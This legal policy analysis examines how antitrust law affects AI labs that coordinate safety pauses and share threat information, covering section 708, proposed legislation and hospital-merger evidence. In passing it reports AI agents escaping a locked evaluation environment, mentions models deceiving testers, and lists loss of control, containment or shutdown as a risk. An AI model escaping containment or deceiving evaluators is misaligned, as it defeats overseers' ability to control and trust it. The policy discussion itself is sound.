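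In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), an investor challenged the fixed commissions that members of the exchange charged on smaller trades. Congress had given the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) power over these rates, and the SEC had just abolished the fixed commissions after reviewing them for years. The Supreme Court held that the exchange was immune because a court could otherwise have used antitrust law to forbid rates that the SEC was entitled to permit.

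The Court set out the test more fully in *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007). Investors accused leading investment banks of jointly forcing buyers of popular new shares to pay more, for example by promising to buy further shares later at higher prices. The Court asked whether a regulator had authority over this conduct, whether it used that authority, whether securities and antitrust law might impose conflicting requirements, and whether the conduct was central to what securities law regulates. It answered yes to all four questions and threw out the antitrust claims.

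The SEC disapproved of much of the conduct the investors alleged, and the Court assumed that it always would. Implied immunity can therefore block an antitrust suit over conduct that the regulator forbids. The SEC could still punish the banks for that conduct.

The labs would fail at the first question because no federal agency has statutory power to approve or stop training runs, and the review before release is voluntary. The closest existing power is export control, which the executive branch used for 18 days against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, as Just Security recounts. That episode shows that the government can restrict a particular model, but export control law covers who may receive a model abroad. It doesn't make any official responsible for judging whether four companies may stop training in the United States.

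Creating a new AI regulator would not necessarily give the labs antitrust immunity. When Congress opened local telephone service to competition in 1996, it included a clause in the statute saying that antitrust law would continue to apply. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court held that this clause ruled out implied immunity. Congress could include the same clause in an AI statute if it distrusted the labs.

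### How section 708 works

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 covers voluntary agreements among private companies. It originally let the President immunise almost anything that companies did at the government's request under such an agreement. In 1975 Congress replaced that power with a defence that companies can raise in court, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020).

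In 1991 Congress added another condition. A company can use the defence only if the President or a delegate has "authorized and actively supervised" the agreement. The Supreme Court had already decided *Midcal* (1980) and *Patrick v. Burget* (1988), so a court would probably look to these and other state-action cases to interpret those words.

Under section 708, which is now in the U.S. Code, an agreement normally has to go through five steps:

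1. The President finds that conditions exist that "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs".
2. The President, or a delegate whom the Senate has confirmed, consults the industry. A delegate must first consult the Attorney General and the FTC, at least ten days ahead, and obtain the Attorney General's approval.
3. The delegate issues rules for making and carrying out such agreements, again with the Attorney General's approval.
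4. The delegate chairs the drafting meetings, which the Attorney General and the FTC chairman, or people they send, also attend. The public gets seven days' notice. Both agencies receive a verbatim transcript.
5. The delegate certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary. The Attorney General separately finds, after consulting the FTC chairman, that neither a less anticompetitive agreement nor the absence of any agreement could reasonably achieve the purpose.

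Once the agreement is in force, a federal employee must attend every meeting to carry it out. The companies keep minutes and other records, which the delegate, the Attorney General and the FTC chairman can inspect. Either the delegate or the Attorney General can change or end the agreement at any time after consulting the other and the FTC chairman, and anything the companies do afterward is not protected. The agreement expires after five years unless the delegate and the Attorney General renew their written findings.

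Outsiders can usually attend meetings and read the records. Officials can close a meeting or withhold a document for reasons such as protecting classified information or trade secrets, and a pause among AI labs would often involve both. A member of the public who thinks officials have withheld too much can ask a federal court in Washington to review the decision.

### What the defence is worth

The defence applies to civil and criminal cases under federal antitrust law "or any similar law of any State". It therefore covers more state law than a California statute, which could not protect a lab from New York's antitrust law.

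But it is still a defence, so the labs would have to prove that they followed the rules and the agreement, that the agreement covered what they did, and that an official actively supervised it. If the agreement mentioned only training runs and the labs also held back a finished model, they would have no defence for holding back the model. A plaintiff can also defeat the defence by showing that a company acted in order to violate the antitrust laws. With an approved agreement and transcripts of the meetings, the labs might well win without a trial, but they could not count on an early dismissal.

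The Congressional Research Service also thinks the defence probably does not cover claims under state consumer protection statutes, because Congress defined "antitrust laws" in section 708 to exclude rules against unfair or deceptive practices. Some commentators disagree, because such claims can substitute for antitrust claims and may count as "similar". A federal court has let consumer protection claims proceed against generic drug makers accused of fixing prices. An AI subscriber could likewise try to argue that a pause was an unfair business practice.

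Section 708 may also help a company that is sued for breach of contract. The company has a defence if it broke the contract mainly because of something it did during an emergency to carry out an approved agreement. A lab that missed an April deadline for delivering a new model to a customer could raise this defence, but it would have to show that there was an emergency, and it would still have to limit the customer's losses.

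### The pandemic agreement

President Trump invoked section 708 for the COVID-19 pandemic on 27 March 2020. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) published a draft agreement on 19 May and held a public meeting on it two days later. The agreement took effect that August and set up a committee of officials and companies, chaired by a senior FEMA executive, to deal with shortages of medical supplies. Members could share information about bottlenecks and future demand, and cooperate in making and distributing equipment. The draft limited the defence to acts that the chair or another designated FEMA official oversaw and approved. It did not protect companies for anything they did before joining or after leaving.

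The pandemic agreement shows that rivals can work together under close federal supervision during a national emergency. It is less useful as a precedent for a pause, because its members were trying to get more masks and medicines to hospitals, and a court could easily see how that served the public. Drafting alone took more than seven weeks, even though the whole government treated it as urgent.

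### Could section 708 cover the four-lab pause?

The wording of section 708 could cover a pause. Until 2009, voluntary agreements had to help defend the country by developing preparedness programmes and expanding productive capacity and supply. A pause limits supply, so it would have been a poor fit. In 2009 Congress replaced that language with "national defense". The section's heading still includes "expansion of production capacity and supply", and a plaintiff would surely point to it, but a heading cannot normally override the text below it.

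The finding of a direct threat also looks possible. The Defense Production Act defines national defence broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. An AI model that can break into a defended network without human help might threaten power companies and hospitals, and a President could reasonably treat that as a threat to national defence. The finding would be harder to make for a vaguer worry, such as that AI is progressing too fast.

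The Attorney General's finding is likely to be the hardest to obtain. An obvious alternative is for each lab to stop only when its own model fails, so the labs would have to justify stopping the other three as well, for up to 90 days. They would face much the same question at the third step of the rule of reason, but only after showing a benefit to competition. Under section 708 they can rely on national defence instead, which avoids the problem that defeated the engineers in *Professional Engineers*.

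The timetable works only if the government prepares in advance. A delegate who contacted the Attorney General and the FTC on 1 March, the day the first model failed, could not begin consulting the labs until 11 March. The law has a shortcut for disasters, but the President must personally decide to use it, and a failed laboratory test does not qualify because the shortcut is available only after an event that "degrades or destroys critical infrastructure".

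The government could instead approve the agreement in January, as a state office could, and then would only have to confirm the failure in March. An official who called a closed meeting for this would have to notify the Attorney General, the FTC and Congress in writing beforehand, but the public notice could come up to ten days after the meeting. If the Attorney General found on day 40 that the danger had passed, they could end the pause, and the labs would have to resume competing.

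A federal employee who only sat in on the calls would probably not count as an active supervisor, and the Attorney General's January finding would not establish whether a particular model failed in March. The safest course is for the delegate to confirm each pause in writing.

Two features of section 708 should reassure smaller developers. Participants must be "reasonably representative" of their industry or the relevant part of it, so the largest labs could not easily limit the agreement to themselves. Joining is also voluntary, so a developer that stayed out could keep training, which is the agreement's main weakness for the labs that join.

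It is unclear which agency should run the agreement. The Energy Department has its own rules for section 708 in the Code of Federal Regulations. FEMA's rules allow a separate government sponsor, who must call or approve each meeting in advance. An agency that knows more about AI could perhaps use those rules instead of writing new ones.

### Would a President use it?

Section 708 is one of the few permanent provisions of the Defense Production Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Most of the act's other provisions expire on 11 December 2026 under the stopgap text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026). GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that President Trump signed the stopgap in early September.

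Section 708 would survive a lapse, but the act's broad definition of national defence would expire, so the labs might have to argue about what that term means. A House bill would extend the expiring parts to 2031 and put more emphasis on public health in the definition. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April, but the Senate had no matching bill by August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

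Politics is a bigger obstacle than the expiry date. The defence covers only agreements that the President initiates, so the labs cannot draft a pause and submit it for approval. The current administration has dismissed their request for an exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. An administration that thinks the labs want to shut out competitors is unlikely to invite them to sign a pause. Even if a later administration did invite them, its successor could end the agreement.

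The labs also cannot avoid this by asking for an order under another part of the act. One provision protects people from damages when they comply with such an order, but under section 708, nothing else in the act gives immunity from antitrust law.

### The research act: smaller damages for joint ventures

The two best-developed proposals for AI labs start from other statutes. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) suggests amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress first passed in 1984 to encourage joint research. Courts must apply the rule of reason to ventures that qualify. If the members notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual loss. Defendants can also recover their legal fees from a plaintiff who sued frivolously or in bad faith.

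This would suit a joint testing laboratory. If the four labs hired engineers together to build the hacking test and run it on each lab's models, they could file a notice to avoid treble damages. In the earlier illustration, where subscribers lost $120 million, the labs would owe $120 million instead of $360 million. Nobody in government would have to approve the venture or review it afterward, so the notice would not amount to supervision.

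The pause falls outside the act, which, as Felstead points out, excludes agreements to restrict output. The act also generally excludes promises by a venture's members to stay out of other research and development, unless the venture needs those promises to protect confidential information. A promise to stop training is almost exactly that kind of promise, so the labs could not bring the pause under the act by adding it to the contract for their testing laboratory.

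Felstead proposes that Congress allow output restrictions that are "demonstrably linked to risk mitigation". Each restriction would need a specific trigger, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability, and a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. The four-lab agreement has such a trigger and a time limit. But if the amendment gave a pause only the protection the act gives other ventures, the labs would still have to justify the pause under the rule of reason, where a court may refuse to count safety as a benefit. Congress would also have to tell courts to count safety as a benefit, or exempt the pause outright.

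Even for milder work, the act helps less than it seems to. According to Just Security, much of the useful collaboration on AI security is too fast and informal for the contracts that notification requires. For example, an engineer who discovers a trick that works on every lab's model would want to call a colleague at a rival lab immediately, without first forming a joint venture.

### The cybersecurity act: a model for warnings

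The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust law when they share cyber threat indicators or defensive measures, or help each other deal with a threat, for a cybersecurity purpose. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC had announced that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Some companies' lawyers were still nervous because the announcement did not bind private plaintiffs. Twenty months later, Congress provided in the Act that such sharing "shall not be considered a violation of any provision of antitrust laws".

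Companies do not need an official's approval for the exchange and do not have to report it to the antitrust agencies. Congress instead kept the exemption narrow. It does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts, or let rivals exchange prices, customer lists or plans for future competition.

In the running example, the first lab could probably use the act to tell the other three how its model broke into the network, because a security weakness is the kind of information Congress meant the act to cover. It could not use the act to agree with them on a 90-day stop or to tell them that its next model will be three months late.

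The act's coverage of other AI safety information is less clear. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that it already covers relevant research, but would prefer an express exemption for AI. Just Security says the act does not cover the current risks from AI. Coverage probably depends on the risk. Password theft is a cyber threat whether or not the thief used AI, but a model that deceives its testers may not threaten any computer system.

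The best evidence that this uncertainty matters is testimony about distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another's. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation by foreign labs. They "have not had a conversation about how to counter it", he said, because of antitrust concerns. His testimony is not disinterested, since the labs have a commercial interest in stopping others from copying their products. But it is more specific than most complaints about antitrust law, because it identifies a conversation that the labs did not have.

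The Schiff-Banks bill would apply the approach of the 2015 act to AI and extend it to joint delays, which is a much larger step than protecting warnings. The Just Security article presents the 2015 act as a good precedent, which is unsurprising because its two writers advised the bill's sponsors. The act is a good precedent for sharing information, but it offers little guidance on delays because Congress never let companies use it to hold back their products.

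The 2015 act may not last much longer. It lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025, and its protections now run only until 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend them through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, and this has led to a deadlock (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). Labs that rely on the act for their warnings need a plan in case it lapses again.

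## What would the bill before Congress exempt, and how much supervision does it require?

The Schiff-Banks bill would exempt the four-lab pause from antitrust law if the labs notified the Justice Department first and could later prove they had paused for safety. No official would have to approve the pause, or even read the notice. The bill, formally the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, takes much of its wording from the 2015 cybersecurity act, but the part on delays is new.

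Supporters have said more about the warnings than about the delays. On 23 July 2026, the sponsors presented the bill as a way to combat distillation by foreign adversaries and other national security risks (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). In a statement published by the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026), a Google vice president welcomed clear rules for sharing threat intelligence and working on benchmarks but did not mention delays.

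### The six risks

The exemption covers efforts to reduce six risks, each of which the bill defines as the potential for something to happen:

1. China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or an entity under their control, steals, distils, develops or deploys AI in a way that significantly threatens national security.
2. AI substantially helps somebody develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
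3. AI disrupts critical infrastructure, or makes its operators lose control of it, with a likely significant impact on security or public health or safety.
4. AI substantially reduces the ability of its developer, the government or others responsible for it to monitor it, contain it or shut it down.
5. AI improves AI by itself, or substantially helps to, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the first four.
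6. AI is vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of any of the above, or that benefits one of the four countries.

The list leaves out a lot of what people call AI safety. Two labs could not use the bill to jointly delay a companion chatbot that harms teenagers, or a model that would put many people out of work. For the risks that are listed, however, the word "potential" sets no minimum probability. The four-lab agreement fits easily, because a model that can break into a defended network could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

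A general speed limit is harder to fit under the exemption, because the labs' notice has to describe a specific covered risk, and a cap on perplexity, such as the one Pachocki proposed, is not aimed at any particular weapon or attack. The labs would probably rely on the fourth risk and argue that more capable models are harder to oversee. That argument is reasonable for Pachocki's plan, under which a lab waits at each limit until it can understand and monitor its models.

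### What companies could do together

Under the first half of the exemption, two or more companies could exchange information or assistance about a covered risk. "Assistance" includes software, hardware, data and personnel, so one lab could lend another its security engineers. The companies would not have to notify the government of these exchanges. The sponsors' one-page summary (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, 2026) mentions advance notice "before any coordinated action", but the bill requires notice only for delays and other limits.

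The second half would let companies agree to delay or otherwise limit the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI. Agreements to test less could serve safety. OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked environment during an evaluation, and labs might sensibly agree not to run such tests again until they have built better environments.

Cloud providers, chipmakers and outside evaluators could use the exemption, as well as frontier labs. It also covers state antitrust law. The bill borrows the 2015 definition, which includes state antitrust laws only to the extent that they are consistent with the federal ones. It adds that state laws are consistent to the extent that they do not conflict, presumably to stop a plaintiff from arguing that a stricter state law falls outside the exemption.

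### Proving the motive

Companies must act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. However, the bill allows other purposes for "not more than an insubstantial part of the relevant action". It does not specify how large a part is insubstantial.

The exemption is an affirmative defence, so if a subscriber sues, each lab has to show that it more likely than not acted in good faith and solely for the purpose the bill specifies. A judge can rarely decide a question about motive from the complaint alone, so the subscriber's lawyers would probably get to read the labs' emails first. Immunity is supposed to spare the labs the expense of that discovery.

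Suppose the third lab's next model is two months late, and its finance chief writes that the pause "gives us time to catch up". The lab would say that catching up was a lucky side effect of the pause, not its purpose, but a jury might disagree. The lab would probably have kept state-action immunity despite that email, but its exemption under the Schiff-Banks bill would depend almost entirely on its motives.

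Using the earlier illustration's figures, a 90-day pause would cost subscribers $60 million, or $180 million after trebling. Each lab has to prove only its own good faith and purpose, so the third lab might face the whole $180 million while the other three keep the exemption. But a plaintiff would argue that an agreement cannot be exclusively for safety if one of its members joined for another reason. The bill's text does not settle this, so a lab's lawyers would worry that its rivals' emails, as well as its own, could threaten its exemption.

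A company that receives information or assistance must also use it for a security purpose and have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses. When the first lab explains how its model broke into the network, the others could share the explanation with their security engineers but should keep it from the people who plan releases. A lab without such controls would lose the exemption even if nobody misused what it received.

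### The ban on price-fixing covers only half the bill

The bill does not let companies use subsection (a)(1), which covers information sharing and assistance, to fix prices, divide up a market, monopolise, boycott anyone or exchange price or cost information. It places no similar restriction on subsection (a)(2), which covers delays and limits.

The difference may have a practical reason. Just Security gives the example of labs that first release a powerful model only to trusted partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos, so that Chinese labs cannot distil it straight away. If several American labs have comparable models, they would all have to restrict access together, because Chinese labs need access to only one. Customers who had to wait would call that a boycott, and a general ban on boycotts might prevent this coordination.

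But because of the omission, the bill could exempt agreements that have little to do with a pause. Suppose two cloud companies that also build AI agree not to rent chips to a startup because they think its security is poor. Their agreement limits the training of AI, and the bill does not require the AI to be their own. The startup would lose its business, and the cloud companies would say they were protecting its model from theft. They would have to prove that this was their exclusive purpose, but the startup could not simply rely on the ban on boycotts.

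Or suppose the labs agree to charge at least $1,000 a month for a model that is good at hacking, to keep petty criminals from using it. That is a price floor, but it also limits the model's use. Courts generally read antitrust exemptions narrowly, and a judge might well refuse to extend this one to prices. Congress could avoid the argument by applying the bans on price-fixing and exchanging prices to both halves. It could also limit the second half to delays of the companies' own models.

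### A letter to the Justice Department

Before companies start a coordinated delay or limit, they must send the Assistant Attorney General in charge of the Antitrust Division a written notice detailing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. The companies do not have to attach test results, propose an end date, wait for an answer or report on what happens afterwards. The bill also sets no maximum length for a pause.

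The Justice Department must keep the notice from the public, along with anything derived from it that would reveal its substance. Some secrecy makes sense, since the notice may describe a weakness that hackers could exploit. But the bill does not provide for a redacted public version, so the department could not publish even the length of the pause. Labs may announce a pause themselves, but they don't have to.

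The department may use the notice only in connection with an injunction. Read literally, this restriction would prevent the department from using a notice about a dangerous model to plan AI policy or warn other developers. It might even prevent the labs from showing a judge their own notice to prove they had sent it. A court would presumably apply the restriction only to the government, but Congress should say so.

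The Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction against conduct that violates the antitrust laws. The exemption would not block the injunction if the labs failed to prove their security purpose, or if the Attorney General showed that the conduct was reasonably likely to increase covered risks overall despite that purpose.

Under an administration that dislikes pauses, the Attorney General could use this second ground to argue that a 90-day stop in America lets Chinese labs catch up and makes everyone less safe. Dangerous AI development by China is itself a covered risk, but the court would need evidence that the pause increases it. If the pause does lower the overall risk and the labs' motives are good, the Attorney General could not stop it merely because it costs subscribers too much or lasts longer than necessary, since the bill would not require anyone to weigh the safety gained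 against the competition lost.

### The four labs on 1 March

If the first lab's model fails on the morning of 1 March, the labs can send the notice before noon and stop all four training runs that afternoon. They could also have sent it in January, when they signed the agreement. Either way, they can stop much sooner than they could under a state AI office that needs 48 hours to confirm the failure, and far sooner than if they had to start the section 708 procedure from the beginning.

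The Schiff-Banks bill would not require the labs to explain why the three that passed must stop too. Section 708, by contrast, requires the Attorney General to find that no less anticompetitive agreement would do. Under the bill, that question might come up only in a lawsuit, as evidence about motive. If the labs had known all along that the other three models were safe, a jury might doubt that the labs stopped them for safety reasons.

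Suppose the first lab finds and repairs the fault by day 40. Under section 708, officials could end the protection that day. Under the bill, the labs could continue the pause until 30 May unless a court intervened. But it would become harder for them to prove that the pause was meant exclusively to reduce a risk, because that risk would no longer exist. To continue past 30 May, they would need to send another notice, since the first covered only 90 days.

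This makes private lawsuits the main check on a pause that lasts too long, but people can sue only if they know about the pause. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, the plaintiffs based their case on public essays and posts. If four labs paused quietly, their subscribers would notice only that new models arrived a little later than expected.

The bill would do little for the defendants in *Buist* if they had already agreed to slow down, because it requires companies to give notice before a delay begins. Any talks about testing and security would have a better chance of protection if Congress made the exemption apply to past conduct, which the current text does not expressly do.

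### How far this falls short of active supervision

Companies would obtain the bill's exemption by notifying the government of their plans, without waiting for approval. The table compares this with the active supervision a state would have to provide.

| | Active supervision | The Schiff-Banks bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the pause? | A public official who does not take part in the market | Nobody has to, though the Antitrust Division receives a notice |
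| When? | Before the pause starts, on the FTC staff's advice | Possibly never; a court reviews it if somebody sues |
| On what standard? | Whether the substance of the pause fits the state's policy | Whether the labs' purpose was exclusively security, and whether the pause raises overall risk |
| Who can stop it? | The official can veto or change it | The Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction |
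| How public is it? | The official should explain the decision in writing, on the FTC staff's advice | The notice is secret |

If *Midcal* applied, the bill would pass the first part of the test and fail the second. The text expressly mentions delays, so Congress would have clearly chosen to let companies delay AI together. But no official would have reviewed the substance of any particular delay. The Justice Department could only sue, whereas the officials in *Ticor* had a veto, even if they did not use it properly.

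Failing the test would not make the bill invalid. *Midcal* limits states' power to exempt conduct from federal antitrust law, but Congress may make exceptions to its own law with as little supervision as it likes, as it did in 2015. The comparison still matters because an unsupervised restraint may serve the companies that wrote it more than the public, whether a state or Congress exempted it.

### Why the drafters chose speed

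The bill's drafters wanted engineers to be able to call each other without waiting for a lawyer. Two advisers to the sponsors argue in Just Security that if a company's lawyers must first analyse the antitrust risk in detail, a busy researcher may not bother to ask. Startups have less money for such reviews.

Companies can seek advance clearance by asking the Justice Department for a business review or the FTC for an advisory opinion, but the answer often takes months. In late 2024 the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000, so lawyers now have less official guidance.

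The drafters also worry about how fast other developers catch up. Just Security cites testimony by Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and now lead by 4 to 6, partly because of distillation. A three-month review could use up half of the remaining lead.

These are good reasons not to require approval for a warning, but they are weaker for a pause. An emergency may justify letting four labs stop before anyone has reviewed the decision, but a 90-day pause leaves plenty of time to review it afterwards. If an official took two weeks to examine the test results, 76 days of the pause would remain. The need for speed doesn't explain why nobody ever has to look at the evidence.

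The writers think the safeguards make abuse "highly unlikely". The burden of proof is a serious safeguard because a general counsel would hesitate to approve a sham pause that the company might have to defend before a jury. But it works by threatening companies with a lawsuit, so it may also deter some honest pauses. Every lab probably has mixed motives, and a lab that does would get less certainty from this bill than from an official who had examined and approved the pause.

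### Earlier versions gave officials more power

Representative Bob Latta of Ohio proposed an earlier version in June, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It would have protected companies that exchange information or assistance to coordinate "strategies" for delaying AI. The July bill would protect companies that "coordinate or enter into agreements" to delay it. A plaintiff could have argued that Latta's wording let labs discuss a pause but not agree to one. The July wording removes most of that doubt.

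Latta's version also gave the government more control. The labs would have had to notify both the Attorney General and the FTC, and would have had no exemption if either determined that they were acting in bad faith or "otherwise unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". An official could therefore have objected to the pause's effect on competition, even if the labs sincerely wanted to make AI safer.

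This was closer to a veto, but it still wasn't active supervision, because neither agency had to examine anything. It was also risky for the labs because the amendment set no deadline for the determination. A new administration could perhaps have made one years later about a pause its predecessor had accepted. The July bill protects the labs from that by requiring the Attorney General to prove a case in court.

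Schiff and Banks filed an amendment on 13 July, between these two versions (reproduced in the Congressional Record, 2026). It kept most of Latta's wording, including the official's power to remove the exemption by a determination, but dropped the FTC. Their bill, ten days later, also dropped the official's power to remove the exemption.

The list of risks also differs from the one in the two earlier versions. The bill no longer counts a significant impact on "national economic security" when AI disrupts critical infrastructure, and it covers self-improving AI only if it creates a "substantial" risk of serious harm, rather than a "reasonable" one. The drafters also moved the threat from foreign adversaries from fifth place to first and added distillation to it. The text now sounds more like a national security bill, although it protects a joint pause more clearly than the earlier versions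 did.

Latta and eight other members from both parties introduced the House version, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), on the same day as the Senate bill, and it went to the Judiciary Committee. Neither the Senate bill nor the two amendments would make the exemption depend on an official's approval or on continuing supervision.

### The attempt to use the defence bill

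The sponsors also tried to attach the exemption to the defence authorisation bill, which Congress has passed every year since 1961. Latta wrote his June amendment for the House's defence bill, and Schiff and Banks wrote theirs for the Senate's. The Senate ordered their amendment to "lie on the table", which meant senators could take it up later but had not debated it.

Democrats then voted in mid-July against starting debate on the Senate's defence bill because they opposed the war with Iran and the bill's cost, according to an article on Sen. Jim Banks's office website (2026). By mid-October, the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had only got through committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

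*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the defence bill. By October, according to Law360, AI companies were approaching Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together.

On 8 December the House Armed Services Committee released what it called the final defence bill, which runs to 4,110 pages and includes much unrelated legislation. It is unclear whether the AI exemption is part of it. According to Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, the two chambers also seemed to disagree about how to proceed, because the Senate wanted to combine the defence bill with other measures, including one to fund the government after 11 December. If the exemption has not become law when the current Congress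 ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

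## Has supervised immunity protected the public in other industries?

The best evidence on supervised immunity comes from hospitals. Since 1992, ten hospital mergers in the United States have gone ahead under a certificate of public advantage, which gives competing hospitals antitrust immunity in return for continuing state supervision. Supervision usually held prices down when the state chose the right limits and kept enforcing them. It did less for the quality of care, and several states stopped supervising while the monopolies remained. Airlines and shipping companies have similar arrangements with the federal government, one much stricter than the other.

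### How a certificate works

Hospitals that want to merge apply to the state, often arguing that one of them will otherwise close. Officials decide whether the likely benefits outweigh the loss of competition. If they approve the merger, they issue a certificate with conditions, such as price caps, quality targets and required local spending. They must then supervise the merged company for as long as the certificate lasts, because the state-action doctrine gives it immunity only if the state actively supervises it.

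In a policy paper, FTC staff (2022) counted seven certificates that each allowed the only two general hospitals in an area to merge. The supervisors of the merged hospitals therefore had to do what competition between the two had done before.

### Prices during supervision and afterwards

*Certificates of Public Advantage and Hospital Mergers* (Garmon and Bhatt, 2022) studied the long-run effects of four hospital mergers from before 2015. As *Evaluating Substitutes for Federal Antitrust* (Chun, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) explains, it compared each merged hospital with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other hospital systems in the same state. The weights are meant to make the mix resemble the merged hospital before its merger, so that researchers can attribute a later gap in prices to the merger or its supervision.

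The FTC staff paper collects price estimates for the same four systems, each relative to similar hospitals:

| Hospital system | What the state limited | Prices under the certificate | Prices after it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission, North Carolina | Profit margin, costs and employment of doctors | Up at least 20% in one study, 25% on average in another | Up another 38% |
| Benefis, Montana | Revenue | In line with similar hospitals | Up at least 20% |
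| Palmetto, South Carolina | Rates and revenue, mainly in the first years | No extra increase | Had not ended |
| MaineHealth, the hospital it acquired | Profit margin | Up 8–13%, not statistically significant | Up almost 50% |
| MaineHealth, its main hospital | Nothing | Up 38% | Up 62% |

Montana's result is the best evidence that supervision can work, because Benefis had no local competitor to hold its prices down. Palmetto still had competitors, so supervision may have contributed little to its result. Maine regulated the acquired hospital but left the group free to raise prices at its main hospital, 20 miles away. North Carolina's limits on margins and costs also failed. A cap on profit margin does little to control prices, since a hospital can charge more if it also spends more.

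Garmon and Bhatt conclude that properly designed regulation can restrain prices, but two of the four certificates were badly designed. Three of the four expired or were repealed after the hospitals lobbied. Montana's legislature ended supervision of Benefis over the objections of the state's attorney general. North Carolina repealed its law in 2015, and four years later a large for-profit chain bought Mission, although the state had approved the original merger partly to keep such chains out. By then the hospitals had been one organisation for two decades, and the FTC considered an antitrust case impractical.

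### What a price cap can do to quality

Chun and colleagues compared seven mergers under certificates with 44 unsupervised mergers, weighted to match the seven on how much competition they removed. They followed each merger for four years, during which any supervision was still in force. Compared with prices at hospitals that did not merge, prices fell by 7.3% after mergers under certificates and rose by 6% after unsupervised mergers.

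Mortality within 30 days of admission rose by 0.8 percentage points at hospitals with certificates and 0.5 points at those without. The difference was statistically significant for heart attacks and heart failure, but not overall. Among the hospitals with certificates, those with the most restrained prices tended to have the largest rises in mortality.

Their model offers an explanation. Suppose a patient's treatment costs *c*, plus *d* for each unit of quality, and the state caps the price at *P*. Let *e* be how strongly demand responds to quality: if quality rises by 1%, the hospital attracts *e*% more patients. The most profitable level of quality is then:

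*e* / (1 + *e*) × (*P* − *c*) / *d*

If *P* is $10,000, *c* is $8,000, *d* is $1,000 and *e* is 1, the hospital provides one unit of quality. After a merger, patients have fewer hospitals to choose from, so *e* might fall to 0.5 and quality to two-thirds of a unit. If the state then lowers the cap to $9,500, quality falls to half a unit. The merger makes care worse even though the hospital obeys the cap.

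Chun and colleagues estimate that certificates saved $551 million a year in spending and cost $575 million a year in lost lives. The saving is relative to an unsupervised merger, but the cost in lives is relative to no merger. Compared with no merger, the saving would be only about $300 million, which strengthens their conclusion that certificates are a poor substitute for blocking a merger. This comparison does not show that supervision is worse than leaving a merged hospital unsupervised. All of these estimates are rough because they cover only seven mergers.

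### Ballad Health

The largest merger under a certificate created Ballad Health in 2018, when Tennessee and Virginia let the two main hospital systems in a mostly rural part of Appalachia combine. Ballad now has 20 hospitals and is the only hospital option for most of the region's 1.1 million people.

Tennessee gave Ballad an A in every year it issued a grade. But only 5% of the score depended on the quality of care, according to KFF Health News' *Tennessee Gives This Hospital Monopoly an A Grade*. Ballad earned another 15 points out of 100 for reporting more than 50 other measures, however bad the numbers were. In the year to June 2023, the state gave Ballad 93.6 points even though it missed about three-quarters of the state's quality baselines. Patients admitted from its emergency rooms that year had waited a median of nearly 11 hours, over three times as long as when the monopoly began.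 KFF Health News calculated that if those 15 points had depended on performance, Ballad would have scored about 79.7, below the 85 that Tennessee considered satisfactory.

Virginia was doing even less, and by May 2024 its latest published review covered the 2020 fiscal year. After *Ticor*, it would be risky for a company to rely on such a late review to defend its immunity.

Tennessee rewrote the terms in 2025. The Tennessee Department of Health says it doubled the weight of quality improvement to 40% of the score. KFF Health News' *Ballad Health’s Hospital Monopoly Underperformed. Then Tennessee Lowered the Bar* reports that the state also lowered the score Ballad needs for the state's highest finding from 85 to 70 and awarded up to 20 points for supplying data. The state will not publish its new quality baselines until 2027, a year before the certificate expires.

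Ballad and Tennessee have a serious defence. Ballad Health (2022) points out that one hospital in the region had closed before the merger and several others were in financial trouble. The Tennessee Department of Health's *Certificate of Public Advantage Department Annual Report* (2026) credits Ballad with preserving rural hospitals, including one it reopened in Lee County, Virginia. Ballad provided $65.8 million in charity care in fiscal 2025, above its $45.5 million baseline. Its rate of pressure ulcers had fallen by more than 80% since 2017.

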